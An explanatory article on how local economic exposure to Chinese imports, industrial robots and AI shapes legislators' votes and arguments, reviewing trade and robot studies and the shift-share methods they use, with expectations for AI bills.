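# How local economic exposure shapes legislators' votes and arguments on artificial intelligence

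## How a local economy can influence a legislator's vote

Most legislators represent a place, such as a congressional district, a state or part of a city. Places depend on different industries, so an economic change that barely affects one can close the largest employer in another. Economists and political scientists have long studied whether legislators' votes reflect these differences. Their best evidence concerns the surge of imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s and the spread of industrial robots, both of which came before the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI).

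Congress and state legislatures have considered bills on the safety of advanced AI systems, AI's effects on jobs, whether states may write their own AI rules, and data centers. AI could replace some workers and enrich others, and the two groups often live in different places. Some legislators also worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that misuse or loss of human control of AI causes mass harm or even human extinction. That risk varies little between districts, so a local economy can't directly explain concern about it. But the local economy may affect whether a legislator thinks the risk is worth raising, and whether the legislator raises it together with jobs.

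Few studies connect a district's economy to legislators' votes on AI. Much of the reasoning therefore relies on methods from research on trade and robots. Those methods have weaknesses that matter more for AI than they did for imports.

### Four kinds of exposure

Economic exposure is how much of a place's employment or income could change because of a shock such as imports, robots or AI. Different kinds of exposure push a legislator in different directions, so a study that combines them can easily find no overall effect because the separate effects cancel out.

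Displacement is the most familiar kind of local economic exposure. Machines or software take over tasks that local people did for pay, and employment or wages fall. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the arrival of about one more robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007 lowered the share of an average area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, relative to an area with no exposure to robots. Researchers studying AI usually start by measuring AI exposure, the share of local work made up of tasks that AI can do or already does. High exposure does not necessarily mean job loss. Software that drafts documents might replace a paralegal, or it might let the firm lower its prices and attract enough new clients to keep everyone busy.

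Some places gain technology jobs. In a district with many AI developers and chip designers, and restaurants that serve them, income rises as the industry grows, so a rule that slows the industry hurts the local economy.

A local industry can also suffer without any employer automating a job. American factories lost customers to Chinese imports regardless of what machines the factories used. AI could similarly hurt a town that depends on music or film, because its songs and films would have to compete with generated ones.

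A data center can also raise local electricity bills, use a lot of water and make noise. These effects reach people who will never work in technology, such as retirees and nurses, so this kind of exposure has little to do with the local mix of jobs.

One place can have several kinds of economic exposure at once. A county with a new data center may gain construction wages and property tax revenue while its households pay more for power, so its representative could cite a real local interest to defend a vote either way. Anyone explaining an AI vote by exposure therefore has to name the kind of exposure and the vote it predicts before looking at the result, because otherwise almost any vote could be made to fit.

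### Four routes from exposure to a vote

A sitting member may change position to keep the seat. If layoffs at home make the old position likely to lose votes, the member may abandon it before the next election. The same person should then vote differently after the layoffs than before. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, found a change of this sort on trade bills in the US House. Members in close races should have the most reason to adapt, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Giger et al. (2019) found that Democrats, but not Republicans, respond more to their constituents after a close election.

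After an economic shock, voters may instead elect someone else. The district's vote can then change without any legislator changing their mind, because the new member brings a whole set of positions, most of them unrelated to the shock. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that districts with more import competition became more likely to elect Republicans. A factory closure in 2005 could therefore affect a vote on AI in 2026, even if AI played no part in the closure or the election. That would be a real effect of the local economy, but a poor guide to how AI's own effects on the district will influence its legislator's vote.

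Employers and unions can also press a local interest on legislators when most voters pay no attention. They have lobbyists and money, and they grade legislators' votes. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), which lobbies for small firms, graded New Mexico's legislators on eight tax, regulatory and judicial votes in 2025 and 2026 and published the names of the 38 with perfect records. In *38 New Mexico Legislators Earned 100% Voting Records on Small Business Issues*, NFIB cautions that the record "does not reflect every element considered by a legislator when voting". Unions such as the AFL–CIO also issue scorecards. If local interests influence votes mainly through lobbying, the number of exposed workers matters less than how well they are organized. A company with two thousand local employees and a full-time lobbyist may have more influence than twenty thousand office workers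 with a vague worry about software.

The remaining route is information. Legislators can respond only to what they believe about the people they represent, and those beliefs can be wrong.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) describes an experiment with the New Mexico legislature, which met in a special session in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. The researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Because the selection was random, the two halves should not differ on average in party, seniority or the state of their local economies. Legislators who received their district's results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than those who did not.

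This is causal evidence, which is rare in the study of legislatures, and it suggests that at least some members had been voting against their districts' views without knowing it. But it concerns a district's opinion on a spending package, not its economy. A member could know exactly how many constituents work in call centers without knowing whether they want the state to regulate AI.

The size of the effect is also in some doubt. Legislators talk to each other, so the survey results may have reached members who were not supposed to get them, which would shrink the measured gap between the two halves. A 2014 reanalysis by the political scientist Alexander Coppock allowed for such spillovers and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. That result came from a coding error that treated all legislators as equally close to one another in ideology. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock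 2017) corrected the error and withdrew the conclusion. Its best estimate of the direct effect was −0.25, meaning a chance of voting for the bill roughly 25 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.625 to 0.175, which includes zero. But the estimate pools members whose districts liked the bill with members whose districts disliked it, so it doesn't overturn the finding that informed members voted more like their constituents. The experiment is too small to detect the spillovers themselves.

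Voters can also adopt their legislator's view of AI, in which case the district's opinion and the legislator's vote will match even if the legislator never listened to constituents. A simple survey cannot show who influenced whom, and this problem is probably worse for AI safety than for taxes or wages, because many voters have no settled view of AI safety. Broockman and Butler's *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* isolates the legislator's influence on voters through field experiments. State legislators sent constituents official letters with randomly assigned content, and some of the letters stated the legislator's position on an issue.

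### Putting a number on exposure

The trade and robot studies use a shift-share measure. It multiplies each industry's share of local employment by that industry's national or foreign change, and adds up the results:

exposure of place *c* = sum over industries *i* of (local employment share of *i* × change in *i*)

The shares describe the place, while the changes, or "shifts", are what is happening to each industry in the wider world. For example, many people make furniture in one invented district, Alder, and cars in another, Birch.

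| Industry | Share of jobs in Alder | Share of jobs in Birch | Rise in imports per US worker in the industry | New robots per thousand workers in the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture | 20% | 2% | $20,000 | 0.5 |
| Cars | 5% | 15% | $2,000 | 10 |
| Everything else | 75% | 83% | $0 | 0 |

Alder's exposure to imports is 0.20 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $2,000, or $4,100 per worker. Birch's is 0.02 × $20,000 + 0.15 × $2,000, or $700. With the same employment shares but robots in place of imports, Alder's exposure is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.6 robots per thousand workers, and Birch's is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 10, or 1.51. Alder is nearly six times as exposed to imports as Birch, but Birch is two and a half times as exposed to robots as Alder. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) points out that the real studies of Chinese imports and of robots also combine similar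 past employment shares with different shocks. For AI, researchers can use occupations or tasks instead of industries, and the places most exposed may differ from those most exposed to imports or robots.

The $4,100 is not a forecast of job losses in Alder. It is also calculated as if every furniture maker in the country faced the same pressure, so a workshop in Alder that sells expensive chairs to loyal customers counts the same as one that sells cheap tables.

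The row for everything else can cause another problem. Imports and robots mostly affect manufacturing, so a place with more factories of any sort tends to get a higher number. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) warn in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* that when the shares in the formula add up to less than one, the measure can vary between places just because that total varies. A researcher might then attribute to robots something that is true of factory towns in general. Comparing places with similar amounts of manufacturing reduces this risk.

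### Why the studies use foreign robots and foreign imports

If members from districts with many new robots vote differently from other members, the robots may not be the reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that American carmakers might buy robots because their unions have pushed up wages, or that a recession in Detroit might hit the car industry and change what it buys. The wage pressure or the recession could then affect jobs and votes even without the robots.

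The usual remedy is an instrument, which is a variable that predicts the exposure but has no other connection to the outcome. For robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo used adoption by the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. A wage dispute in Michigan doesn't make a factory in Turin buy robots, so if carmakers in all these countries add robots at about the same time, the most likely common cause is better robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo multiplied American employment shares by the European changes to predict each area's exposure to American robots, then related only the predicted part to the outcome. They used employment shares from 1970, before the robots arrived, so robots could not have affected them. *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) applies the method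 to politicians, with a slightly different list of seven European countries.

The trade studies apply the same logic to other countries' imports from China. American imports of a product can rise because Chinese factories got better at making it, or because American demand or producers changed. If other countries' imports from China also rise in the same industries, the cause is probably in China.

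The method fails if another shock hits the same industries in all the rich countries at once, because the foreign numbers would then reflect that shock too. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this in several ways. The industries that adopted robots were mostly not those facing Chinese competition (the correlation was 0.15 overall and −0.39 within manufacturing), and areas with high exposure to robots showed no unusual trends in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990.

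Borusyak and colleagues describe two ways to justify a shift-share instrument, and readers can test any study of this kind against them. The first relies on the shifts. For example, if a lottery handed out subsidies to industries, places would still differ in many ways, but their average subsidy would be a matter of luck, provided the lottery covered many industries. With only a few, a coincidence could explain the whole result. The robot data have 19 industries, and carmaking uses 38 percent of the robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked that it was not driving their results. The second justification relies on the shares. It requires that places with more and less of a given industry would have followed parallel paths without the shock. This is a demanding condition for votes, because carmaking districts may have been moving to the right for years over issues unrelated to robots.

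European robot adoption worked as an instrument because Europe adopted robots first and American industry followed. AI has no obvious equivalent, because much of it comes from American companies and reaches other rich countries at nearly the same time. The effect of data centers on votes is even harder to isolate, because companies choose the sites and may choose places whose politicians already welcome them.

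Even with a good instrument, researchers can only compare places with each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers national employment by about 0.2 percentage points, half the local figure, because cheaper goods benefit people elsewhere. Similarly, if worry about AI rises everywhere at once and moves every legislator by the same amount, a comparison of districts will show no effect on votes.

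### What a voting record can and cannot reveal

Researchers study legislators' choices using roll-call votes, in which the clerk records each legislator's vote by name. They often condense thousands of these votes into a NOMINATE score, which estimates a legislator's left-right position. Legislators who usually vote together get similar scores, on a scale from −1 at the far left to 1 at the far right. According to *About the project* by Voteview, the academic database of these scores, the main dimension has separated liberals from conservatives through most of American history, and a second has at times captured splits within the parties over matters such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

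The ideology score is useful for AI mainly as a baseline. It gives a fair guess at how a member would vote on ideology alone, and a member who departs from that guess may have a local reason. The score can mislead as a measure of the local economy's effect, because AI bills make up a tiny part of the record and a member could reverse course on AI while hardly moving on the scale. In research on trade, Feigenbaum and Hall found that votes changed on trade bills but not on other bills, and a general score would largely miss that change. Petrova and colleagues, however, found a shift to the right in the general scores of members from manufacturing areas with more robots.

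Party is the biggest obstacle to measuring a local economy's effect on votes. Suppose every district full of software engineers elects a Democrat and every district full of farms elects a Republican. A party-line vote on AI would then look exactly like a vote on local interest, and no statistical method could separate the two. If there are enough exceptions, such as Republicans from technology suburbs, researchers can compare members of the same party whose districts differ in economic exposure. But this comparison can miss part of the local economy's effect. If import competition helped a Republican win the seat, the local economy acted partly through party, and holding party constant removes that part of the effect. A careful study reports results with and without holding party constant.

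Legislative districts also don't match the areas economists use to measure local labor markets. These areas, called commuting zones, are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The slides for *Importing Political Polarization?* show an extreme case, North Carolina's 12th congressional district, which stretched for more than 100 miles along Interstate 85 and took in parts of Charlotte, Greensboro and Winston-Salem. Autor and colleagues divided the country into pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. They gave each piece the exposure of its commuting zone and weighted it by its share of the district's voting-age population. If a third district drew 60 percent of its adults from Alder's labor market and 40 percent from Birch's, its exposure to imports would be 0.6 × $4,100 + 0.4 × $700, or $2,740. District maps also change after each census, so a district's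 number may refer to different people in 2010 and in 2012. Autor and colleagues left out comparisons across that break, except in the few districts whose borders stayed the same. For senators, a statewide average can combine a technology hub and a farming region into a figure that describes neither.

Some votes carry little information even when exposure is measured perfectly. A budget or defense bill may contain one clause on AI among hundreds of others, and a member who votes for it may dislike the clause or may not have read it. An amendment on the clause alone is much better evidence. A nearly unanimous vote is also uninformative, even if its subject is clear, because there is almost no difference between members for exposure to explain. The NOMINATE method drops any roll call in which the minority is smaller than 2.5 percent, which means ten or fewer dissenters when all 435 House members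 vote. Unanimity can also mean that the leadership kept anything divisive off the floor.

Sponsored bills and speeches are also evidence of where a member stands. A vote can have legal consequences and forces nearly everyone to take a side, even reluctant members, but the leadership chooses the question and the party presses members to vote its way. A sponsored bill is better evidence of what a member cares about, because the member chose the subject. But sponsoring a bill takes little effort, most bills never reach a vote, and a legislator who sponsors nothing on AI may still support regulating it. Speeches take even less effort, but they are the best source for a legislator's frame, the aspect of an issue that the speaker presents as the problem, such as jobs, safety or competition with China. A legislator from a factory district may speak about AI and jobs because constituents are losing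 work, because the argument polls well nationally, or because it helps to sell a bill that the legislator wants for other reasons. Since a speech alone can't show which reason applies, it helps to check whether the member gave up anything for the position, for instance by voting against the party.

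## Chinese imports and votes in the US House

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. American imports from China grew fastest just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Commuting zones with more industries that made the same goods lost more jobs, and their tax revenues and house prices fell, according to the research that Autor and colleagues review. Equitable Growth (2025), a Washington research organization, also reports lower earnings for low-wage workers, more children in poor single-parent families and more deaths from drug overdoses, mainly among men.

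This trade shock is an unusually good test of whether a local economy affects votes in Congress. It hit some districts far harder than others, and because it began in Chinese factories, American politicians didn't choose which districts it hit. Feigenbaum and Hall used it to study how members voted, and Autor and colleagues to study who won the seats. Their findings seem at first to contradict each other.

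### How members voted

Feigenbaum and Hall examined House roll calls from 1990 to 2010, using the local import shocks that Autor, Dorn and Hanson had first studied. A larger shock in a member's district made the member vote more in favor of limiting imports on trade bills, but made no difference to votes on other bills.

The lack of change on other bills makes the result on trade bills more convincing. If the hard-hit districts had been drifting to the right for reasons unrelated to China, their representatives should also have voted differently on taxes and abortion. Any explanation other than imports has to account for a change in trade votes alone. However, "all other bills" pools thousands of roll calls, so a change on a small group of them, such as those on unemployment benefits, could be too small to detect in the average.

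The shocks also had no effect on whether incumbents won reelection, whether they faced a primary challenge or which party held the district. Feigenbaum and Hall argue that incumbents saw the electoral danger and protected themselves by changing their position on trade. They point out that the effect on votes on trade bills was strongest where incumbents were most at risk of losing. Autor and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that import competition raised support for protectionist bills equally among representatives from safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as much among those from competitive districts.

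Feigenbaum and Hall's argument is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same incumbents had they kept voting for free trade. Reelection rates would also have stayed flat if voters didn't care about these votes. The effect was twice as large in competitive seats, which favors the argument. But members in safe seats also changed their votes, and fear of losing explains that less well. Lobbying by local employers and unions might explain it, as might concern for people who had lost their jobs.

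In a 2017 revision of their paper, however, Autor and colleagues reported an anti-incumbent effect in their own data. They also objected that research on trade votes compares districts with each other instead of following each district over time. If they are right, the difference in votes may come partly from hard-hit districts electing more protectionist members, and less from sitting members changing their minds. But new members would probably differ on other issues too, and Feigenbaum and Hall found no such difference.

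Members also responded to import competition on some issues related to trade. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing* combines district-level figures on Chinese imports with congressional votes and finds that legislators from hard-hit districts took positions hostile to China. These votes include foreign-policy measures that rebuke China but would not help local manufacturers. There are few enough of them to be consistent with Feigenbaum and Hall's null result for other bills as a whole, but they suggest that members considered which country their constituents blamed as well as which policies would help them.

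*Did U.S. Politicians Expect the China Shock?* finds that constituent interests played a moderate role compared with ideology in the yearly votes between 1990 and 2001 on whether to keep normal trade relations with China, which meant ordinary low tariffs. The votes began after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, so a member might vote against China over human rights, as well as out of dislike for free trade or to protect factories at home. The study accounts for all of these motives. It also finds that members seem to have foreseen the first wave of imports in the early 1990s, but not the wave around 2000, when China entered new industries.

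Protectionist votes rarely led to protectionist laws. Hosek and Peritz (2022), in *Local Labor Markets and Party Elite*, find that the House quickly sidelines local interests as trade bills advance. Party leaders control which bills go forward, and the few that become law open markets further. Studying only enacted laws would therefore miss most of the effect of local economies on members' behavior.

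### Who won the seats

Autor and colleagues followed the 432 congressional districts outside Alaska and Hawaii from 2002 to 2010 and then to 2016. For each industry, they divided the growth in imports from China between 2002 and 2010 by the size of the American market for its goods in 1991. If that market was worth $100 billion and imports from China grew by $10 billion, the industry's figure is 10 percentage points. A commuting zone with 5 percent of its jobs in that industry, and no other jobs exposed to China, has a figure of 0.5 percentage points.

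That is close to the gap Autor and colleagues use to express their results, the 0.49-point difference in exposure between a district at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th. The figures below all compare two such districts, called the more exposed and the less exposed district.

For their instrument, they replaced American imports from China with those of eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and used employment shares from ten years earlier. They also controlled for the share of local jobs in manufacturing, so they were mostly comparing factory towns that made goods China came to export with those that made other goods.

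Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican rose 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. This effect is large but uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 23 points.

The Republicans who gained were conservatives. Autor and colleagues judged each member's ideology by the member's campaign donors, and split each party at its 2002 midpoint into a moderate half and a more extreme half. From 2002 to 2016, the probability of electing a conservative Republican rose by 13.2 percentage points more in the more exposed district, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Moderate Democrats lost the most, with losses equal to 86 percent of the conservatives' gain, or about 11 points, based on figures in Autor and colleagues' October 2019 manuscript. That estimate is also imprecise.

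Surprisingly, the Republican share of the vote did not rise. To explain this, Autor and colleagues compared competitive and safe districts. Republicans seem to have gained vote share in the 179 competitive districts, where a few points can decide the seat, and lost it in the 124 safe Republican districts, where they could lose some votes and still win. None of these estimates is precise. But the researchers also found that exposure made narrow Republican victories more likely and victories by more than 20 points less likely, which fits this explanation. Turnout was 2.6 points higher in exposed districts, and donors on the left and on the right gave more money there. Donations from moderates did not clearly increase.

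The direction of the change depended on the district's racial makeup. In the 2019 manuscript's estimates, conservative Republicans gained 14.8 points in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white, while moderate Democrats lost 9.4 and liberal Democrats lost 5.0. In the remaining counties, liberal Democrats gained 21.5 points and moderate Democrats lost 21.1, so the party balance stayed the same. Republicans gained seats overall because 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities.

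The published article still reports this contrast but warns that splitting the data further increases the risk of false positives. The warning matters because the result for majority-white counties, which make up most of the country, is not significant even at the 10 percent level over the full period, while the clearest estimates come from the much smaller group of other counties.

Autor and colleagues offer two main explanations for the split, which they can't separate with the data. Job losses raise demand for government benefits and cut local tax revenue, so groups may compete harder for public money and back politicians they think will fight for them. Hardship may also strengthen people's attachment to a racial or ethnic group, which candidates can exploit.

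### From draft to publication

The paper changed considerably between 2016 and 2020, and people still cite the early versions. In the April 2016 draft, Autor and colleagues classified members by their roll-call votes and compared only the elections of 2002 and 2010. They claimed "strong evidence" that exposed districts had removed moderates from office. In the 2020 article, they classified members by their donors, extended the period to 2016 and added evidence on donations and television news. They described the evidence for an ideological realignment as "strong though not definitive".

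Donor scores cover losing candidates, who never cast a vote in Congress, but they are a less direct guide to how a member will vote. In a note to the 2019 manuscript, Autor and colleagues repeat the test with vote-based NOMINATE scores for 2002 to 2010, and the main result holds. The more exposed district becomes about 18 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican, compared with about 15 points using donor scores. Moderate Democrats account for two-thirds of the offsetting loss, and liberal Democrats neither gain nor lose.

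The 2017 revision also reports that exposed districts got different voting records because they elected new people, while officeholders who stayed did not shift. But a general score like NOMINATE barely changes when a member shifts only on trade votes, and the version that Autor and colleagues used also allows a member's position to move only in a straight line over time.

### Why both findings can be right

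The two studies cover different years and measure different things.

| | Feigenbaum and Hall | Autor and colleagues, 2020 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 1990–2010 | 2002–2010, extended to 2016 |
| Main outcome | Votes on trade bills and on all other bills | Party and ideology of the election winner |
| Measure of ideology | Roll-call votes | Campaign donors |
| Effect on trade votes | More protectionist | Not measured |
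| Effect on party control | None | Republican gains from the 2010 election onward |

The two studies appear to conflict only in the last row, mostly because they cover different years. Feigenbaum and Hall's election results stop with the Congress chosen in 2008. Autor and colleagues also find that exposure had little effect on party control in the elections of 2004, 2006 and 2008. The Republican gains they report appear in November 2010, when many candidates of the conservative Tea Party movement won seats in Congress.

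Import competition can also change how a district's representative votes on trade and later who holds the seat. A Democrat from a furniture district might start voting against trade deals in 2003 without changing position on any other issue. The Democrat might then hold the seat until 2010 and lose it to a conservative Republican who also opposes trade deals. Feigenbaum and Hall would record the new trade votes, and Autor and colleagues would record the defeat. If members of both parties from exposed districts vote for protection, voters give up little of it by choosing the Republican. This helps explain why voters hurt by imports would turn to a party that had endorsed free trade since the 1950s.

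The replacement effect rests heavily on the 2010 election. By then the import boom was nearly over, and the country was emerging from a severe recession under a new Democratic president. Exposed districts might have reacted more strongly to the recession than to Chinese imports, or years of factory closures might have made them more likely to react to the recession. Autor and colleagues report similar effects for 2012, 2014 and 2016, but these estimates aren't fully independent of the 2010 result. The researchers leave out the change across redistricting, which reached almost every district in 2012, so the 2012 estimate nearly repeats the 2010 one. The results for 2014 and 2016 show that the Republican gains did not reverse, but they don't show a second wave of gains.

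### How well the design isolates China

The trade studies do better than the robot studies on the first of Borusyak and colleagues' two tests, which requires many separate industry shocks. Autor and colleagues had 397 manufacturing industries, compared with 19 in the robot studies. Imports from China grew in at least 343 of those 397 industries in each of the eight comparison countries. The pattern of growth across industries was also correlated with the American one, with coefficients from 0.55 for Switzerland to 0.96 for Australia.

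If rich countries were all automating furniture making while importing more Chinese furniture, the instrumented estimate of China's effect would still include some of the damage from automation. Autor and colleagues partly guard against this by controlling for how much routine work each area did and how easily its jobs could move abroad.

A more practical concern is that the margins of error may be too small. The researchers account for neighbors in the same commuting zone facing the same local conditions. But a furniture town in North Carolina and another in Mississippi also share an industry, so other shocks to furniture makers will affect both. Treating the two towns as unrelated can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Feigenbaum and Hall's study has the same problem. It matters most for results that barely reach statistical significance, such as the 11.8-point Republican gain.

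### Legislators in other countries

Brazil is a useful comparison because trade with China hurt regions whose manufacturers competed with Chinese goods and enriched regions that sold raw materials to China. Campello and Urdinez (2021) found, according to PoliSciData's summary *Localized China Trade Shocks Shape Brazilian Voters' and Legislators' Views*, that these local shocks affected the views of both voters and legislators and could polarize opinion. Views are weaker evidence than votes, since a legislator can dislike imports and still support the party's trade policy.

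A survey of more than 3,500 legislators in 16 Latin American countries provides similar evidence. The Loop's *How trade matters for political outcomes* reports that legislators from areas with less competitive trade, as measured from trade flows and the local mix of jobs, were less supportive of trade agreements. This is a correlation, and it again concerns attitudes rather than votes.

According to PoliSciData, Meyerrose and Watson used roll-call votes in the French Senate to place senators on separate economic and cultural scales, and asked whether local import shocks moved them on either one. They also considered whether local political institutions and the presence of radical competitors affect the response. Two scales suit this question better than the single left-right score common in American research, because a senator who becomes more protectionist and more hostile to immigration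 might move left on the economic scale and right on the cultural one, and a single score could show no movement.

### What to expect on AI bills

If AI affects legislators as Chinese imports did, a member whose district is losing work to AI will first change position on bills that visibly concern that loss, such as one requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. The member's votes on taxes, guns and most other subjects should not change. The shift should be larger in competitive districts and appear in both parties. A strict party-line vote on an AI bill would count against this prediction, because exposed members would have voted the same way as unexposed members of their party.

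The trade precedent gives little reason to expect members with exposed districts to support bills on catastrophic risk, because a requirement to test advanced models for their ability to help build biological weapons does nothing obvious for a laid-off paralegal. But if members voted to punish China because their constituents blamed it, even on bills that brought no jobs back, members whose constituents blame AI companies might be more willing to restrict those companies for any reason, including safety.

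All this depends on voters and members recognizing the cause. Autor and colleagues think trade became politically important because its damage was concentrated in particular industries and regions, where people could easily see it, as when a furniture plant closed and shops filled with Chinese chairs. An accounting firm that stops hiring graduates may never say that software is the reason, and the graduates may live in many districts. If software caused as many job losses as trade did, the response in Congress could therefore be much weaker.

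Effects through elections would take longer and be harder to trace to AI. Republican gains in trade-exposed districts appeared nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization, and the winners were conservative on nearly every issue. If AI's electoral effects are similarly delayed, the AI votes of 2025 and 2026 were cast too early for AI to have changed who held the seats. Those votes could only show sitting members adapting, on the few AI questions that party leaders allowed to reach a vote.

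## Industrial robots and the politicians of manufacturing areas

Industrial robots are in one way a closer precedent for AI than Chinese imports, because they are machines that do work people used to do. Petrova and colleagues studied how American politicians reacted to robot adoption in 722 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016. Using their European instrument, they compared adoption with where the 2016 presidential candidates campaigned and how House members voted. Their controls include each zone's manufacturing jobs, routine jobs and exposure to Chinese imports, so the results should not simply reflect the effects of those imports.

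### Campaign visits in 2016

Each extra unit of robot exposure led to about 0.45 more visits from Donald Trump in November 2016 and 0.84 more in October, although the October figure is significant only at the 10 percent level. These increases are large compared with the average zone's 0.29 and 0.82 visits in those months. The figures come from the paper's tables, but its introduction gives higher ones, 0.7 and 1.03. The text also describes the unit of exposure in one place as a robot per thousand workers and in another as a standard deviation. Trump's visits over the whole period from July to November show no clear relationship with robot exposure, and neither do Hillary Clinton's in any period.

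The November visits may reflect how close the race was in each state rather than exposure to robots. Candidates spend the last week of a campaign in close states, and several of those in 2016 were around the Great Lakes, where many car plants are. Petrova and colleagues compare zones within the same group of neighboring states, but one group contains both Michigan, which was very close, and Illinois, which was not. Detroit would have drawn more visits than Chicago even if neither had robots. However, Clinton needed the same states, and her visits were not associated with robot exposure. Visit data for 2008 and 2012 could help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers could not get them.

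Trump talked about lost factory work on these trips. In June 2016, at a metal recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, he blamed globalization and the politicians who had pursued it. The passage Petrova and colleagues quote doesn't mention machines.

### Votes in the House

Petrova and colleagues measured voting with two scores for 2016, NOMINATE and Nokken–Poole. The Nokken–Poole score estimates a separate position for each member in each Congress, so it can more easily show a sitting member's change of direction. The table gives the effect of one unit of robot exposure, holding the zone's 2012 score constant, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number in the first two columns is a move to the right.

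| Commuting zones | NOMINATE score | Nokken–Poole score | Absolute NOMINATE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.014 (0.024) | 0.010 (0.026) | 0.011 (0.014) |
| Above-median manufacturing | 0.030 (0.016) | 0.027 (0.018) | 0.026 (0.011) |
| Below-median manufacturing | −0.225 (0.235) | −0.304 (0.235) | 0.386 (0.181) |

Across all zones, exposure to robots did not shift members' scores on average. In the zones with more manufacturing, one unit of exposure moved the score 0.030 to the right. That is about an eighth of the standard deviation among those zones, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The Nokken–Poole estimate is nearly the same size but is not significant at that level.

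The last column measures only how far a score is from the center, in either direction. Petrova and colleagues read the increases as a rise in extreme positions. In manufacturing zones, the increase may mostly reflect the same rightward shift, since the average score there was already well to the right of zero, and a Republican who moves from 0.40 to 0.43 also moves away from the center. The estimate for the other zones, 0.386, is more than twice the standard deviation of the absolute scores, but European adoption predicts American robots poorly in those zones, and a weak instrument can produce very inaccurate estimates. The estimate for all zones together is also smaller than for either half and not significant, so the evidence that robots polarized the House is weak.

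The 2012 scores are also odd. A zone with a conservative member in 2012 should usually have had one in 2016, but the tables show a negative relationship between the two years in the manufacturing zones. New district maps took effect between those years, which might weaken the relationship but would not obviously reverse it. Controlling for the 2012 scores may therefore be less effective than it should be at separating the effect of robots from what these places were already like.

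Petrova and colleagues leave open whether members changed their positions or voters replaced them.

### What the score leaves out

Even a solid rightward shift would reveal little about automation policy. Congress passed no law in these years to tax industrial robots or limit their use, and a member's score might have risen by 0.03 because of votes against a tax increase or for stricter border controls.

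The direction of the shift is also a poor guide to whether members support policies on robots. Taxing robots or paying to retrain displaced workers would mean more taxes and spending, which Democrats usually favor, so a member who voted for such bills would tend to move left. If anything, members who moved right became less likely to support these policies. A score like this also can't identify a conservative who votes with the party on everything but would vote to restrict robots if such a bill came up.

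Feigenbaum and Hall could separate trade bills from other bills because Congress voted on trade repeatedly. Nobody can run the same test for robots because there is no comparable set of robot bills.

### Whom workers blamed

One reason for the missing bills may be that workers threatened by machines blamed something else. In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2021) compared the political views of about 1,800 workers who had described their jobs in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey. Wu scored each occupation's risk of automation from 0 to 1, with court clerks much higher than fashion designers. The comparison controlled for workers' party, education, income, nationalism and attitudes to other ethnic groups, and for import competition in their industry.

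Going from the bottom of the risk scale to the top multiplied the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.6 on immigration and 1.4 on free trade agreements. Risk made no clear difference to whether respondents wanted the government to discourage companies from sending jobs abroad, but 70 percent already wanted that.

Trade may really have threatened these workers too, so Wu repeated the analysis with about 1,100 people in jobs that imports hardly affect, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The estimates for trade and immigration were slightly larger in this group. The trade result is good evidence of misplaced blame, since servers have little reason to fear foreign goods. The immigration result is less clear because they may well compete with immigrants for work.

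Past automation had a different effect from future risk. Workers whose jobs were already heavily automated were friendlier to free trade. Wu suggests that these workers had survived automation and perhaps gained from it. Among people who were unemployed or had left the labor force, those from heavily automated occupations were more hostile to both trade and immigration.

All this evidence is correlational. The argument also has a gap, because the risk scores come from researchers and workers don't seem to share their assessment. The political scientist Baobao Zhang reports in *Public Opinion Toward AI* that the correlation between workers' forecasts and some economists' forecasts is as low as 0.11. Workers may feel insecure without knowing why and blame foreigners, which is Wu's explanation. But the risk scores may also reflect something else about these jobs that pushes people toward nationalism.

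According to Inkstick Media's *Italian job part II* (2022), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig argue that automation helps workers whose skills complement the machines and hurts those it can replace. They found that exposure to robots raised support for nationalist and radical-right parties in Europe. In the United States, Trump had more support in 2016 in districts with more robots. But Zhang lists European studies in which workers at risk from automation leaned toward redistribution or mainstream left-wing parties.

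### Telling people about robots

Zhang ran three experiments to test whether workers blame foreigners because they haven't thought about robots. Evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs did not change people's views on trade and immigration or make them keener on retraining programs, as Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports. News articles about the threat to jobs in general, and to readers' own jobs, did not raise support for a larger welfare state or a universal basic income either. These views stayed the same even though the information corrected people's beliefs about the threat to American jobs.

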